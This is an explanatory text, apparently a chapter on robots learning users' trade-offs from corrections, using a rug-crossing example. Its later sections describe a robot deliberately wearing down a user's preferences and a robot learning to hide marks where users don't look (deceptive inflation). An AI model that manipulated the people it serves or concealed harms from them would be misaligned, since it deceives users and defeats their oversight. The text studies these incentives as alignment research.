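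penalty = minutes + *q* × marks²

D beats B when *q* is above 2 and beats C when *q* is below 4, so a robot with *q* = 3 takes D. The robot can learn *q* from corrections with the additive rule, using squared marks instead of marks. With a step size of 0.5, a robot that starts at *q* = 1 takes B. When the user corrects it to D, it raises *q* to 2.5 and takes D from then on.

Their best-performing curve, called SFELLA, treats gains and losses differently. If *x* is the value of an objective, the curve is

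ln(*x* + 1) when *x* is positive, and 1 − exp(−*x*) otherwise

In the rug example, both objectives are losses, so only the second part applies. Measuring time in tens of minutes gives penalties of 8.1 for D, 9.4 for B, 10.0 for C and about 2,980 for A, so the robot chooses D. Measuring it in single minutes makes the exponential penalty for every delay enormous, so the robot chooses A. The robot therefore has to learn both scales, whereas in a weighted sum only the ratio between them matters.

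Smith and colleagues tested their curves in four small grid worlds. In two of them, an agent delivered bottles and might drop one on the way. In the other two, it had to close doors behind it or move a box without pushing it into a corner. They combined task performance and the damage left at the end into one score, which the agent couldn't see. The table gives the average score during 5,000 episodes of training.

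| Task | SFELLA | Threshold | Plain sum | Plain sum, side effects × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Box | −10.3 | 10.8 | −15.0 | 10.9 |

SFELLA beat the threshold on three of the four tasks, though the two performed equally well on those three after training. Both mostly beat the plain sum, which gave the objectives equal weight. The last column, from tests that changed the scale of an objective, is more favourable to weighted sums. When side effects were multiplied by 100, the plain sum did nearly as well as the best method on every task and beat SFELLA on all four. A suitable weight therefore seems to have mattered more than a curve on these tasks. The squared version scored about the same as the plain sum. It assumes that the side-effect reward is never positive,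 but these worlds reward the agent for undoing damage.

None of these agents learned its curve from a user. An earlier workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, suggests that an agent should ask a person for help when the curve rules out the action a plain sum would choose and the agent has no other usable plan. A robot could use a looser version of this rule in the rug example. With *w* at 4.5 and *q* at 3, B is the best route under the weighted sum and D is the best under the squared penalty, so asking the user to choose between them would show which model fits the user better.

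### Learning the shape of the penalty

A squared penalty is still a guess about the user, and here the guess is wrong because it makes eight marks sixteen times as bad as two, while this user's cleaner charges the same for both.

The robot could assume only that more marks are never better, and learn a separate penalty for each number of marks. The correction from C to D shows that one mark is worth less than 4 minutes, and the correction from B to D shows that the second mark adds more than 6. Wei and colleagues learn a curve for a single quantity in a similar way, by splitting it into short straight pieces and working out how much each piece adds. Their questions are lotteries, such as one mark for certain against an even chance of none or two. If a user judges a lottery by its average penalty and prefers the certain mark, the second mark must be worse than the first. The method provably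 converges to the true curve if the user always answers correctly.

The weaker assumption rules out fewer possibilities. The table shows what each model would learn from the same two corrections and then do on the second and third rugs. Crossing either rug takes 10 minutes. A 10-minute detour avoids 5 marks on the second rug, and a 12-minute detour avoids 1 mark on the third.

| Model | What the corrections show | Second rug | Third rug |
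|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Limit of 1 mark | Go around | Cross |
| Slack | 10 to under 14 minutes | Go around | Undecided |
| Weighted maximum | *m* between 10 and 24 | Go around | Undecided |
| Squared penalty | *q* between 2 and 4 | Go around | Cross |
| Any rising curve | First mark under 4 minutes, second adds over 6 | Undecided | Cross |

This user wants the robot to go around the second rug and cross the third. With the rising curve, the robot would have to ask another question about the second rug, because the curve implies only that 5 marks are at least as bad as 2, so the penalty could be 7 minutes or 700. The threshold and the squared penalty give the right choice for both rugs without another question, but only because their assumptions happen to suit this user in these rooms.

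A Gaussian process, which Zintgraf and colleagues used to choose their questions, is a more general way to learn an unknown shape. It can also represent interactions, such as a user who minds marks more when the robot is slow too. Zintgraf and colleagues added imaginary answers to enforce the rule that an option better on every objective is better overall. They also treated each option the user sees as worse than an ideal one and better than the worst possible one.

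A weighted sum can be too rigid even for simple tasks. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes people teaching a robot arm a kind of mini-golf, in which the robot varies only the angle and speed of its shot. A weighted sum of angle and speed can reward hitting further left or right, or harder or softer, but it can't reward aiming at a target in the middle. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) presents Gaussian processes as a compromise between weighted sums, which are too rigid, and models that need huge amounts of data.

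The compromise still requires the user to answer many questions. In the golf study, each person answered 50. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) warns that a Gaussian process may need more observations than a simpler model because it is more flexible. Finding one good option takes fewer questions. In the Amsterdam traffic project, two experts chose among 75 settings with 11 objectives. They stopped after 20 and 22 questions when comparing pairs, and after 8 and 12 rounds when ranking. They arrived at the same setting by ranking but at different ones by comparing pairs. Since nobody knew the experts' true preferences, the study can't show whether they chose the best settings.

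### Average outcomes and single outcomes

With a curved penalty, the robot also has to decide how to account for chance. Suppose it tosses a coin before each trip to choose between B and C. On average, the trip takes 19 minutes and leaves 1 mark. Applying this user's penalty to that average gives a total of 19 + 1 = 20, which is better than D's 21. But no trip leaves 1 mark. Half leave none, for a total of 24, and half leave 2, for a total of 44, so the average total is 34.

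The first calculation takes the utility of the average returns, called scalarised expected returns. The second takes the average utility, called expected scalarised returns. The two are always equal when the utility is a weighted sum, but can differ for any other utility. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) shows that when they differ, two people with the same non-linear utility may want different policies.

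Which one is right depends on how the user experiences the results. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commute. Someone with a flexible employer can be late on some days if they are early on others, so the average matters. Someone who pays a fine for each late arrival needs every trip to be on time. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes a patient weighing a cure against its side effects, who cares about their own outcome rather than the average patient's.

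The difference is largest when a side effect is rare and severe. Suppose route E takes 15 minutes and usually leaves no marks, but has a 1 in 100 chance of knocking over a tin of paint and leaving 100 marks. That would ruin the rug, which this user would wait 5,000 minutes to prevent. The average is again 1 mark, so the utility of averages gives E a penalty of 16, and E looks like the best route. Its average penalty is 15 + 50 = 65, the worst of all. A weighted sum of minutes and marks also ranks E above D for every value of *w*, because E leaves as many marks on average and is 5 minutes quicker.

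Corrections will probably come too late. After 50 trips along route E, there is a 60% chance that nobody has seen a spill, and a robot that treats silence as approval will have become more and more confident. To correct it in time, the user would have to know about the paint.

Harm can also build up over different periods. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) simulated a small company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving a toxic substance. Workers can be harmed by a large dose in one day or by smaller doses that add up over a month or longer. When the program applied the harm curve to each day separately, it mostly kept people on the tasks that suited their skills. When it applied the curve to each month's total, it rotated them, sometimes exceeding the daily limit. When it applied the curve to the long-run average, it protected two workers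 but gave the least experienced one too much. Trying to satisfy all three at once left that worker even worse off. Mertens and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, with three training runs per method, and conclude that nobody yet has a good way to handle several periods together. The same question applies to the rug, because a user who will happily wipe away one mark may feel differently about one mark every day.

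### Should the robot keep the weighted sum?

There is a good case for keeping the weighted sum, because it has only one unknown and lets the robot extend what it learned from 2 marks to 5 or 8 without asking more questions. It is also exactly right for some users. Hayes and colleagues point out that utility is typically linear when the objectives are goods with market prices. For example, if the cleaner charged by the mark, *w* would be the price per mark.

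Weighted sums also work with ordinary reinforcement learning. If a curve is applied to the total marks for the whole trip, the robot has to keep count of the marks it has already made, as it does with some thresholds. Squaring the marks at each step removes the need to keep count, but if route B's two marks come at different steps, their squares add up to 2 instead of 4, which is the same as a weighted sum. Researchers are working on better solvers, and *AETDICE* (2026) proposes a single framework for training with non-linear utilities from recorded data.

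The third argument is that gaps in the front don't matter if the robot may choose between policies at random. Hayes and colleagues explain that mixing policies found with weighted sums is enough to serve any user whose utility rises with each objective, even if that utility isn't linear. The coin toss between B and C is such a mixture, and on average it beats D.

That argument holds only for users who care about averages. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicine, and they reject any reservoir policy that might flood a town, however good its other outcomes. The robot that cycled between B and C already averaged 19 minutes and 1 mark, but the user corrected it every time.

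Often the robot can keep the weighted sum and add what was missing. For this user, the missing feature is whether a trip leaves more than one mark:

penalty = minutes + *w* × marks + *x* × (1 if there are two or more marks, otherwise 0)

The correction from C to D now shows that *w* is below 4, and the correction from B to D shows that *w* + *x* is above 6. With *w* = 1 and *x* = 28, the penalties match this user's for B, C and D. The robot can learn both weights with the methods it already has, as long as it compares whole routes. It is difficult to know which feature to add, though, because the user made both corrections towards D without mentioning a cleaner.

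A robot could start with a single weight and make its model more complex only when corrections contradict each other. Zintgraf and colleagues similarly started with an equally weighted sum and dropped it after a few answers.

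## What if the user's preferences change?

A user whose *w* is 1 has watched the robot take route B for months without complaint. Then they buy a pale, expensive rug, and their *w* rises to 7. On the next trip they move the robot from B to C. The robot can't tell from this one correction that the user's preferences have changed. The user may have moved it by mistake or may want the rug clean only for a visitor, or someone else in the household may have made the correction.

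### Four explanations for the same correction

Later corrections can separate these explanations if the robot records the circumstances of each one.

| Explanation | What the robot sees next | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Corrections to C continue in all circumstances | Move *w* to a new value |
| Different context | Corrections to C come only in some circumstances, and B is acceptable again afterwards | Keep a *w* for each context |
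| Noise | Stray corrections are rare and go in both directions | Hardly change *w* |
| Different user | Corrections depend on who is in the room | Keep a *w* for each person |

If the robot doesn't know who is correcting it, two people with weights of 1 and 7 look like one erratic user. One moves the robot from B to C, the other moves it back, and the estimate stays around 5. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, suggest storing each user's preferred policy and loading it when that person returns.

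Some contexts are harder to recognise because they are inside the user. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that hunger makes people less patient, and that people often plan to wait for a better outcome but change their minds when the moment comes. A user may ask on Monday for route C on Friday, then want route B once they are standing at the door. A robot that treats this stable pattern as two lasting changes will keep relearning the same preferences.

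Each additional correction in the same direction makes noise a less plausible explanation. With β = 0.1, a user whose *w* is 1 would replace B with C 31% of the time, and a user whose *w* is 7 would do so 60% of the time. Five such corrections in a row are about 27 times as likely from the second user. *PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers, uses a similar test. It adds a new interest only after sustained evidence in a consistent direction, and it limits how much any topic's weight can change in one round.

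Another filter checks whether any weight explains the correction well. The method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) re-estimates β for each correction, and learns little from one that its features explain poorly. With a fixed β, the same robot arm swung back and forth after such corrections. Re-estimating β protects *w* from unrelated corrections, but it shouldn't block the correction about the rug, because a higher *w* explains a move from B to C well.

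### Fast and slow learning

Under the additive rule, a correction from route B to route C removes 2 marks, which raises *w* by twice the step size. A robot whose estimate of *w* starts at 1.1 won't take route C unprompted until that estimate passes 5.

| Step size | Corrections needed after the new rug | Estimate after one stray correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.1 |

Suppose the user always steps in after the robot has already left its marks. By the user's new standards, a trip along B has a penalty of 28 and a trip along C has a penalty of 24. The slow robot therefore wastes the equivalent of 80 minutes before it adapts, and the fast one wastes 8.

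The fast robot does worse when the user's preferences haven't changed. If a user whose *w* is still 1 sends it along C by accident, its estimate jumps to 3.1. It still takes route B on this rug, so nobody notices the error. But it now goes around the second rug, which anyone with a *w* below 2 would want it to cross. The slow robot's estimate is 1.3, so it still crosses the second rug.

The robot could instead start with a step of 0.1 and double it whenever consecutive corrections point the same way. Its estimates would then be 1.3, 1.7, 2.5, 4.1 and 7.3, so it would switch to route C after five corrections, and a single stray correction would still move the estimate by only 0.2. The shrinking step that stopped the cycling earlier would make the robot slower to adapt the more corrections it had received. A step that starts at 1 and is divided by the square root of the number of corrections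 is down to 0.1 by the hundredth.

### Forgetting in Bayesian learners

A Bayesian robot has this problem too, although it has no step size. Suppose it considers only two values of *w*, 1 and 7, equally likely at first, with β = 1 and a user who is always watching. Every uncorrected trip along B is evidence for 1. After 20 such trips, the user has to correct the robot 11 times before its average estimate passes 5, and after 100 trips, 51 times.

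The calculation is right if *w* never changes, because then the oldest trip is as informative as the newest. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that exact Bayesian updating doesn't forget. *Online Bayesian changepoint detection for network Poisson processes with community structure* (2024) describes the drawback that past data comes to dominate as it accumulates, making the learner less and less sensitive to new data.

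The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. Before each update, the robot raises every probability to this power and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the probabilities more equal. *Dynamic trees for streaming and massive data contexts* (2012) explains that a factor of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating and a factor of 0 discards the history.

| Forgetting factor | Corrections needed after 20 trips | Corrections needed after 100 trips |
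|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With a factor of 0.9, a trip's evidence has about a third of its original weight ten trips later, so the length of the history soon stops mattering. With a factor of 0.5, one stray correction is enough to send the robot along route C. The robot should also discount old evidence only when it gets new evidence. If it does so on every trip, including those the user doesn't watch, it will drift back to its factory setting while the user is on holiday.

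Gradual forgetting works well when preferences drift slowly. After an abrupt change, such as a new rug, the robot could instead detect the change and start learning from scratch. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) adds a change detector to an ordinary learner and restarts the learner when it detects a change. It also makes the learner try other options on a schedule, because a change may affect only options the learner has stopped choosing. Trying route A on a pale rug to see whether anyone objects would be a bad idea, but the robot can get similar information by asking the user for a comparison.

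Starting again discards knowledge that still applies. A robot that has also learned how close it may pass to the lamp should not forget that because of a new rug. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this problem for a system that chooses which language model's answer to show each user. The system keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error exceeds that average, the system becomes less certain about the combination of features involved and stays as certain as before about the rest.

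They tested it on 1,500 people's ratings of 21 language models, after artificially altering some users' preferences. With moderate drift, it scored 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than always picking the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always picking the best prediction. However, the system receives a numerical rating after every answer, which is much more information than a household robot gets from an occasional push.

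All these methods lag behind the user, because evidence of a change comes only after the robot has acted on the old preference. In *PREFER* (2026), a system that summarises product reviews, the learned weights followed a simulated shift in preference from one topic to another, but with a visible delay.

### Acting on a weight that moves

An agent that learned its task by practice may need more practice before it can act on a new estimate of the user's preferences. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem as the dynamic-weights setting, in which the weights on the objectives change while the agent is learning. The agent receives each new weight, so it never has to infer a preference.

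Their conditioned network takes the weights and the agent's observations as input. The network estimates each action's future total for every objective, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum. The network trains on each remembered experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those it was given earlier. Training with the current weights keeps the agent good at what matters now, and training with earlier weights keeps it from forgetting how to behave when an old preference returns.

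When an agent has taken route B for a long time, its memory contains little else, which doesn't help it learn route C. Abels and colleagues therefore keep a second store of complete past attempts, chosen so that their outcomes differ as much as possible.

They tested the network in a game where a cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel, while the prices, and so the weights, change. When the weights changed abruptly every 50,000 steps, the conditioned network with the varied memory had an average regret of 0.18, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary network trained only on the current weights. When the weights changed continually, the ordinary network settled on one policy regardless of the prices, while the conditioned network came close to the best policy for each set of prices.

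Newer methods have replaced this network but still take the weights as input. *Momba* (2026) compares two 2023 methods that researchers still use as baselines. CAPQL trains one policy in a million steps, while GPI-LS needs 200,000 steps but takes a long time to run. A third method, which trains a separate policy for each of several trade-offs, needs at least 12 million steps. *PCHC* (2026) and *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) apply the approach to humanoid robots.

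de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show the effect in Tetris. Halfway through a game, they switched the weights from dropping pieces quickly and scoring combinations to rotating pieces. The agent soon began rotating pieces much more often, with no further training.

The same researchers found that an agent can take weights as input and still respond to them badly. In a version of Snake, raising the weight on one of the objectives lowered the agent's score on it. This problem doesn't show up in the usual measures. In two of the three games, an agent that ignored the weights had a higher hypervolume than the one that used them. A designer should therefore vary *w* and check that the robot leaves fewer marks on the rug as *w* rises. Otherwise the robot may learn that *w* is now 7 and still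 take route B.

The training also has to include weights as high as 7. A common way to reduce the practice an agent needs is to relabel each experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different trade-off, then reuse it. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can narrow the range of trade-offs the agent learns from. For example, if a simulated hopping robot keeps falling over early, relabelling replaces all the trade-offs it was asked to practise with the one narrow trade-off it achieved.

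### Raising caution after each harm

Another approach doesn't try to find out what the user wants. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust an agent's caution directly from the harm it does. With *w* as the measure of caution, their rule is

new *w* = old *w* + η × (harm − ε)

where harm is a number from 0 to 1 for the latest trip, ε is the average harm the user will tolerate, and η is the step size. If ε is 0.1 and η is 1, a harmful trip raises *w* by 0.9 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.1.

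Suppose any trip that leaves marks counts as a harm of 1. If *w* starts at 1.1, the robot takes route B five times as *w* climbs to 5.6. It then takes route C until *w* falls below 5. After that, it repeats a cycle of one trip on B and nine on C, so one trip in ten leaves marks, as the target allows.

The guarantee is that after *t* trips the average harm is at most

ε + ((*s* − first *w*) / η + *K*) / *t*

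Here *s* is a safe weight, meaning that if *w* stays at *s* or above for *K* trips in a row, the average harm over those trips is at most ε, whatever happens. The proof adds up all the updates to show that the average harm differs from ε by exactly the total change in *w* divided by η*t*. Since *w* stops climbing soon after it passes *s*, that difference shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. In the rug example, *s* is 5 and *K* is 1, so the limit after 100 trips is about 15%, and the robot's actual rate is 14%.

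The guarantee doesn't depend on a model of the user or the room, and it holds even if both change in the worst possible way. But it requires harm to have an upper limit, *w* to start no more than η above *s*, and a safe weight to exist. If the rug covers the whole floor, no weight is safe, and *w* rises forever without preventing any marks.

Lekeufack and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians. The rule adjusted how much weight the robot gave to keeping away from people, aiming for an average distance of 2 metres from the nearest person. With a large enough step size, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, but with the smallest step size they report, it had one. A robot that ignored people took 9 seconds and hit someone, and a very cautious one never arrived. Even the adjusting robot's collision-free runs came within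 1.3 metres of somebody, because the rule controls only the average distance.

The rule tracks a tolerated rate of harm and does not infer what the user prefers. It gives the same routes to a user whose *w* is 1, who wants B every time but gets C nine times in ten, as to a user whose *w* is 7, who never wants marks. Counting complaints about marks instead of the marks themselves would make the rule respond to the user, but it would then lower *w* until somebody complained. Even a user whose preferences it already matched perfectly would have to complain on about one trip in ten. The rule is better suited to harms with an agreed limit than to matters of taste.

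### When the robot changes the user

A robot's own behavior can also change the user's preferences. Suppose a robot takes route A every day in the home of someone whose *w* is 4. After a few weeks the rug is grey, and they no longer notice new marks. If their *w* has fallen to 0.5, route A is now the best route for them, and a robot that learns from their silence will conclude that it always was.

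Or the marks may still bother them, so their *w* is still 4, but they have stopped expecting corrections to help. In both cases the robot sees no corrections. It can tell the cases apart only by asking, or by taking route B for a while and seeing whether the user is pleased.

A robot that plans far enough ahead may even gain from wearing down the user's objections to a dirty rug. With *w* at 4, route A has a penalty of 42 and route B has one of 22. If 20 trips along A are enough to lower *w* to 0.5, those trips add 400 to the total penalty compared with taking B. After that, A has a penalty of only 14, which is 8 less than B's penalty when *w* was 4. The robot makes up the 400 after another 50 trips, so a robot that minimises the user's dissatisfaction over a year of daily trips should deliberately dirty the rug to lower *w*.

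Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences and an agent that can permanently switch the person from one to the other. An agent that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at each moment will make the switch if it plans far enough ahead and the person would be more satisfied on average afterwards than they could ever be without the switch.

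Planning only one trip at a time removes this incentive but doesn't prevent accidental habituation. Carroll and colleagues show that short-sighted planning also creates other dangers. An article recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes readers trust the recommender less later.

### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each.

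| Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The agent may gain by changing them |
| Those they end up with | The agent may change them in any way it likes |
| Those they started with | The person can't change their mind |
| Those they would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help them develop better ones |
| Those of each moment, but the agent must not affect how they develop | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
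| Those of the moment, looking only one step ahead | Later costs stay hidden |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| All of them, and each must prefer the agent's behaviour to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last answer works on the rug in some cases. Suppose the user could carry the box themselves, which would be as bad as waiting 30 minutes. Route B has a penalty of 22 for the earlier self (*w* = 4) and 15 for the later self (*w* = 0.5), so both prefer it to carrying the box. Route A fails because its penalty for the earlier self is 42. Route C passes, but both selves prefer B, so the robot takes B. If carrying the box were only as bad as waiting 20 minutes, no route would satisfy both selves, and the robot would have to leave the box alone.

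Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle the question, partly because welcome and unwelcome influence can produce the same numbers. A user's *w* might fall because the robot wore them down, or because it showed them that the marks brush out easily. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic about building acceptable assistants, since people help each other without a complete theory of how people change.

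For the new rug, the later preference should count, because the robot didn't cause the change and the user, whose *w* is now 7, has to live with the marks. When the robot's own behaviour may have lowered *w*, the user's acceptance is much weaker evidence, and the robot should keep using the earlier weight until the user has had a real choice. It could clean the rug, take route B for a week and then ask which route they prefer. If they still choose A, the later preference should count here too.

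Some users ask an assistant in advance to refuse their later requests. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to order some anyway. If the assistant orders the food, it defeats the purpose of her earlier request, but if it refuses, it overrides what she is asking for now. The assistant could avoid part of the problem by asking Alice at the start how to treat a change of mind.

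The wording of such questions matters too. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. Similarly, a robot could ask "Would you wait 10 minutes for a spotless rug?" or "Would you accept two faint marks to save 10 minutes?" Both questions describe the same choice between B and C, but a robot that always asks the first may end up with a higher *w* than one that always asks the second.

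## What happens when the learned weight is wrong?

A robot that always asks about spotless rugs may learn a *w* of 8 for a user whose true *w* is 4. The error matters only if it changes the route. The regret is then the penalty of the route taken minus the penalty of the best route, both calculated with the user's true *w*. Route B is best for both users below.

| True *w* | Estimate | Route taken | Penalty of that route | Penalty of B | Regret |
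|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | A | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | C | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | C | 24 | 16 | 8 |

For the first user, an estimate that is too low is ten times as bad as one that is too high, but for the second it is only a quarter as bad. The size of the error in *w* is a poor guide to how bad it is, since being off by 4 is as bad for the first user as being off by 0.5 is for the second. Which error is worse depends on the stakes, and on this rug the two are equally bad when *w* is 1.75, where A and C tie.

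The regret from too much caution is limited because route C is never more than 14 minutes slower than route A, but the regret from too little caution has no limit. For a user with a *w* of 100, route A has a penalty of 810, while route C still has a penalty of 24.

These calculations assume that someone can brush the marks out. Suppose instead that the marks are permanent and each bothers the user as much as 4 minutes of waiting every day. The eight marks from one trip along A are then as bad as 32 minutes of waiting a day for as long as the user keeps the rug, or 960 minutes in the first month. A correction after that trip prevents new marks but doesn't remove those eight, whereas the first correction of a needless detour prevents any further delay.

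### A side effect the robot has no feature for

Suppose a dog is asleep by the corner of the rug, and a user whose *w* is 1 moves the robot from B to C to avoid waking it. The robot measures only minutes and marks, so it attributes the correction to the 2 marks. With a step size of 1, two such corrections raise its estimate from 1.1 to 5.1, and it starts taking C unprompted. It still does so after the dog has moved, with a regret of 8 per trip. It also goes around the second rug, where this user wants it to cross, for a regret of 5. It would still pass close to the dog on a route that leaves no marks.

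Some corrections reveal that a feature is missing. If the user moves the robot from C to an even longer clean route of 26 minutes, the new route is 2 minutes worse under every *w*. The best-fitting value of β is then 0, which describes a user choosing at random.

Bobu and colleagues build on this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the source of the method that re-estimates β for each correction. For a push, they compare the user's effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

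β = *k* / (2λ × (effort of the push − least effort))

Here effort is the squared size of the push, *k* is the number of directions in which the user can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Pushing a cup straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table, so β is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may also lower it a little, but turning it is an inefficient way to lower it, so β is low. If β is below a threshold for every candidate weight, the robot can discard the correction or stop and ask what the user meant.

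Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a robot arm that sometimes lacked the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, re-estimating β led to significantly less regret than a fixed β (p = 0.001), and when the arm had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with re-estimation. They did not rate the robot as better at the task, which makes sense because discarding a correction protects the old weights without teaching the robot what was missing. The researchers chose the objectives and calibrated the method on earlier corrections for which they knew whether the robot had the right feature.

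This check would miss the dog, because a *w* above 5 explains a move from B to C. The same thing happened when Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly had little confidence in any explanation, but from another, some demonstrations also kept clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was the reason. The researchers expect this to happen more often as robots consider richer sets of objectives, because a richer set can explain almost any single correction.

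Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, the user can teach it that feature with traces. Ngui and colleagues collect traces in extended reality, where the user can put a virtual robot in bad positions without damaging anything. Teaching a feature takes the user's time, and somebody first has to notice that it is missing.

### A wrong model of the person

The robot can have every feature it needs and still misread the user. Suppose a user with a *w* of 1 considers only the first 14 minutes of any route. To them, B has a penalty of 16 and C seems to have one of 14, so they move the robot to C. A robot that assumes they considered the whole route infers a *w* above 5. A robot that accounts for the 14-minute limit infers only that *w* is above 0.

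*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of mistake with simulated people who had various biases. The biases sometimes hindered learning and sometimes helped it, as long as the learner knew which bias the person had. Assuming that everyone was noisily rational hurt learning far more than the biases themselves did.

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can when actions are continuous. For any set of observed actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which hardly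 affects behaviour overall but completely changes which weights best explain the data.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they prove a more reassuring result under two assumptions. One is that a single set of weights fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that as a weight moves away from its best-fitting value, the log-probability of each action falls at least as fast as a parabola of curvature *c*. The average squared error in the weights is then at most

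(2 / *c*) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure. A better model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error.

For the rug, this limit is loose. If the robot sees only choices between A and B, with β = 0.1 and weights from 0 to 8, then 2/*c* is about 460. A user who picks B 88% of the time when the model predicts 83% has a divergence of about 0.01. The limit on the squared error is then 4.6, so *w* could be off by about 2. With β = 1, *c* is almost zero, which makes the limit too large to be useful.

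The experiments were more encouraging than the limit. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often a robot would slip in a grid world, or who gave too little weight to later rewards. They also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft, in which the players tended to misjudge gravity. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model matched the behaviour more closely. But each experiment involved learning only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad.

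Skalse and Abate (2024) dispute this optimism in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds, and that two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure of error runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. If the robot is even slightly wrong about how much the user discounts the future, or about what actions lead to, they can't guarantee an error below 0.5, where the learned reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

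For example, suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and learns that the user gets 990 points when it enters the hall and loses 1,000 when it leaves one step later. The loss is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 points on entry, so the two cancel and the user's behaviour gives no evidence against them. If the true factor is 0.98, the loss is worth only 980 points, and the robot will make detours through the hall for the 10 points left over. Multiplying both rewards by 100 would raise the leftover to 1,000 points.

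A penalty of minutes plus *w* times marks can't include such a bonus. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those that remain.

They also report that a wrong β alone does no harm. In the earlier example, the same choices implied a *w* of 1 or 4 depending on β because the robot fixed the weight on minutes at 1. If it learns both weights from enough varied choices, a wrong β rescales them equally and their ratio, *w*, stays correct.

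### Harms the user never sees

Users can correct only what they notice. Suppose a new route, F, runs under the sofa, takes 11 minutes, and leaves 8 marks where nobody looks. For a user with a *w* of 4, its true penalty is 43, which is 21 more than B's.

A robot that counts marks with its own sensors will avoid F. But if it learns its penalty function from the user and treats whatever the user allows as harmless, it will assign a penalty of zero to the floor under the sofa. Route F then appears to have a penalty of 11 and beats A whenever *w* is above 1/8. Each correction for visible marks raises *w*, which makes F look even better compared with the routes in view. This incentive can arise without anyone designing the robot to hide dirt, and it arises in any system that learns only from the harms people notice.

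*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for agents trained on people's comparisons. In its model, the agent sees everything, but the person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and judges by the expected result. The agent therefore learns to do what looks best given that belief.

Suppose the user sees a clean-looking rug and puts the chance that the robot went under the sofa at *p*. To this user, Route F seems to have a penalty of 11 + 32*p*, which is below B's 22 if *p* is less than about 0.34. The robot therefore learns to hide its marks from any user whose estimate is below that.

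A very suspicious user causes the opposite problem. If they assume that any trip they didn't watch left 8 marks, an unwatched trip along B seems to have a penalty of 46. The robot can bring the apparent penalty down to 25 by taking 3 more minutes to show them that there are only 2 marks. It will do so on every trip, although the user would have been better off if it had saved the 3 minutes.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the feedback favours a suboptimal policy, that policy must show at least one of the two when compared with an optimal policy that the feedback doesn't favour. The proof assumes that the person makes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to them.

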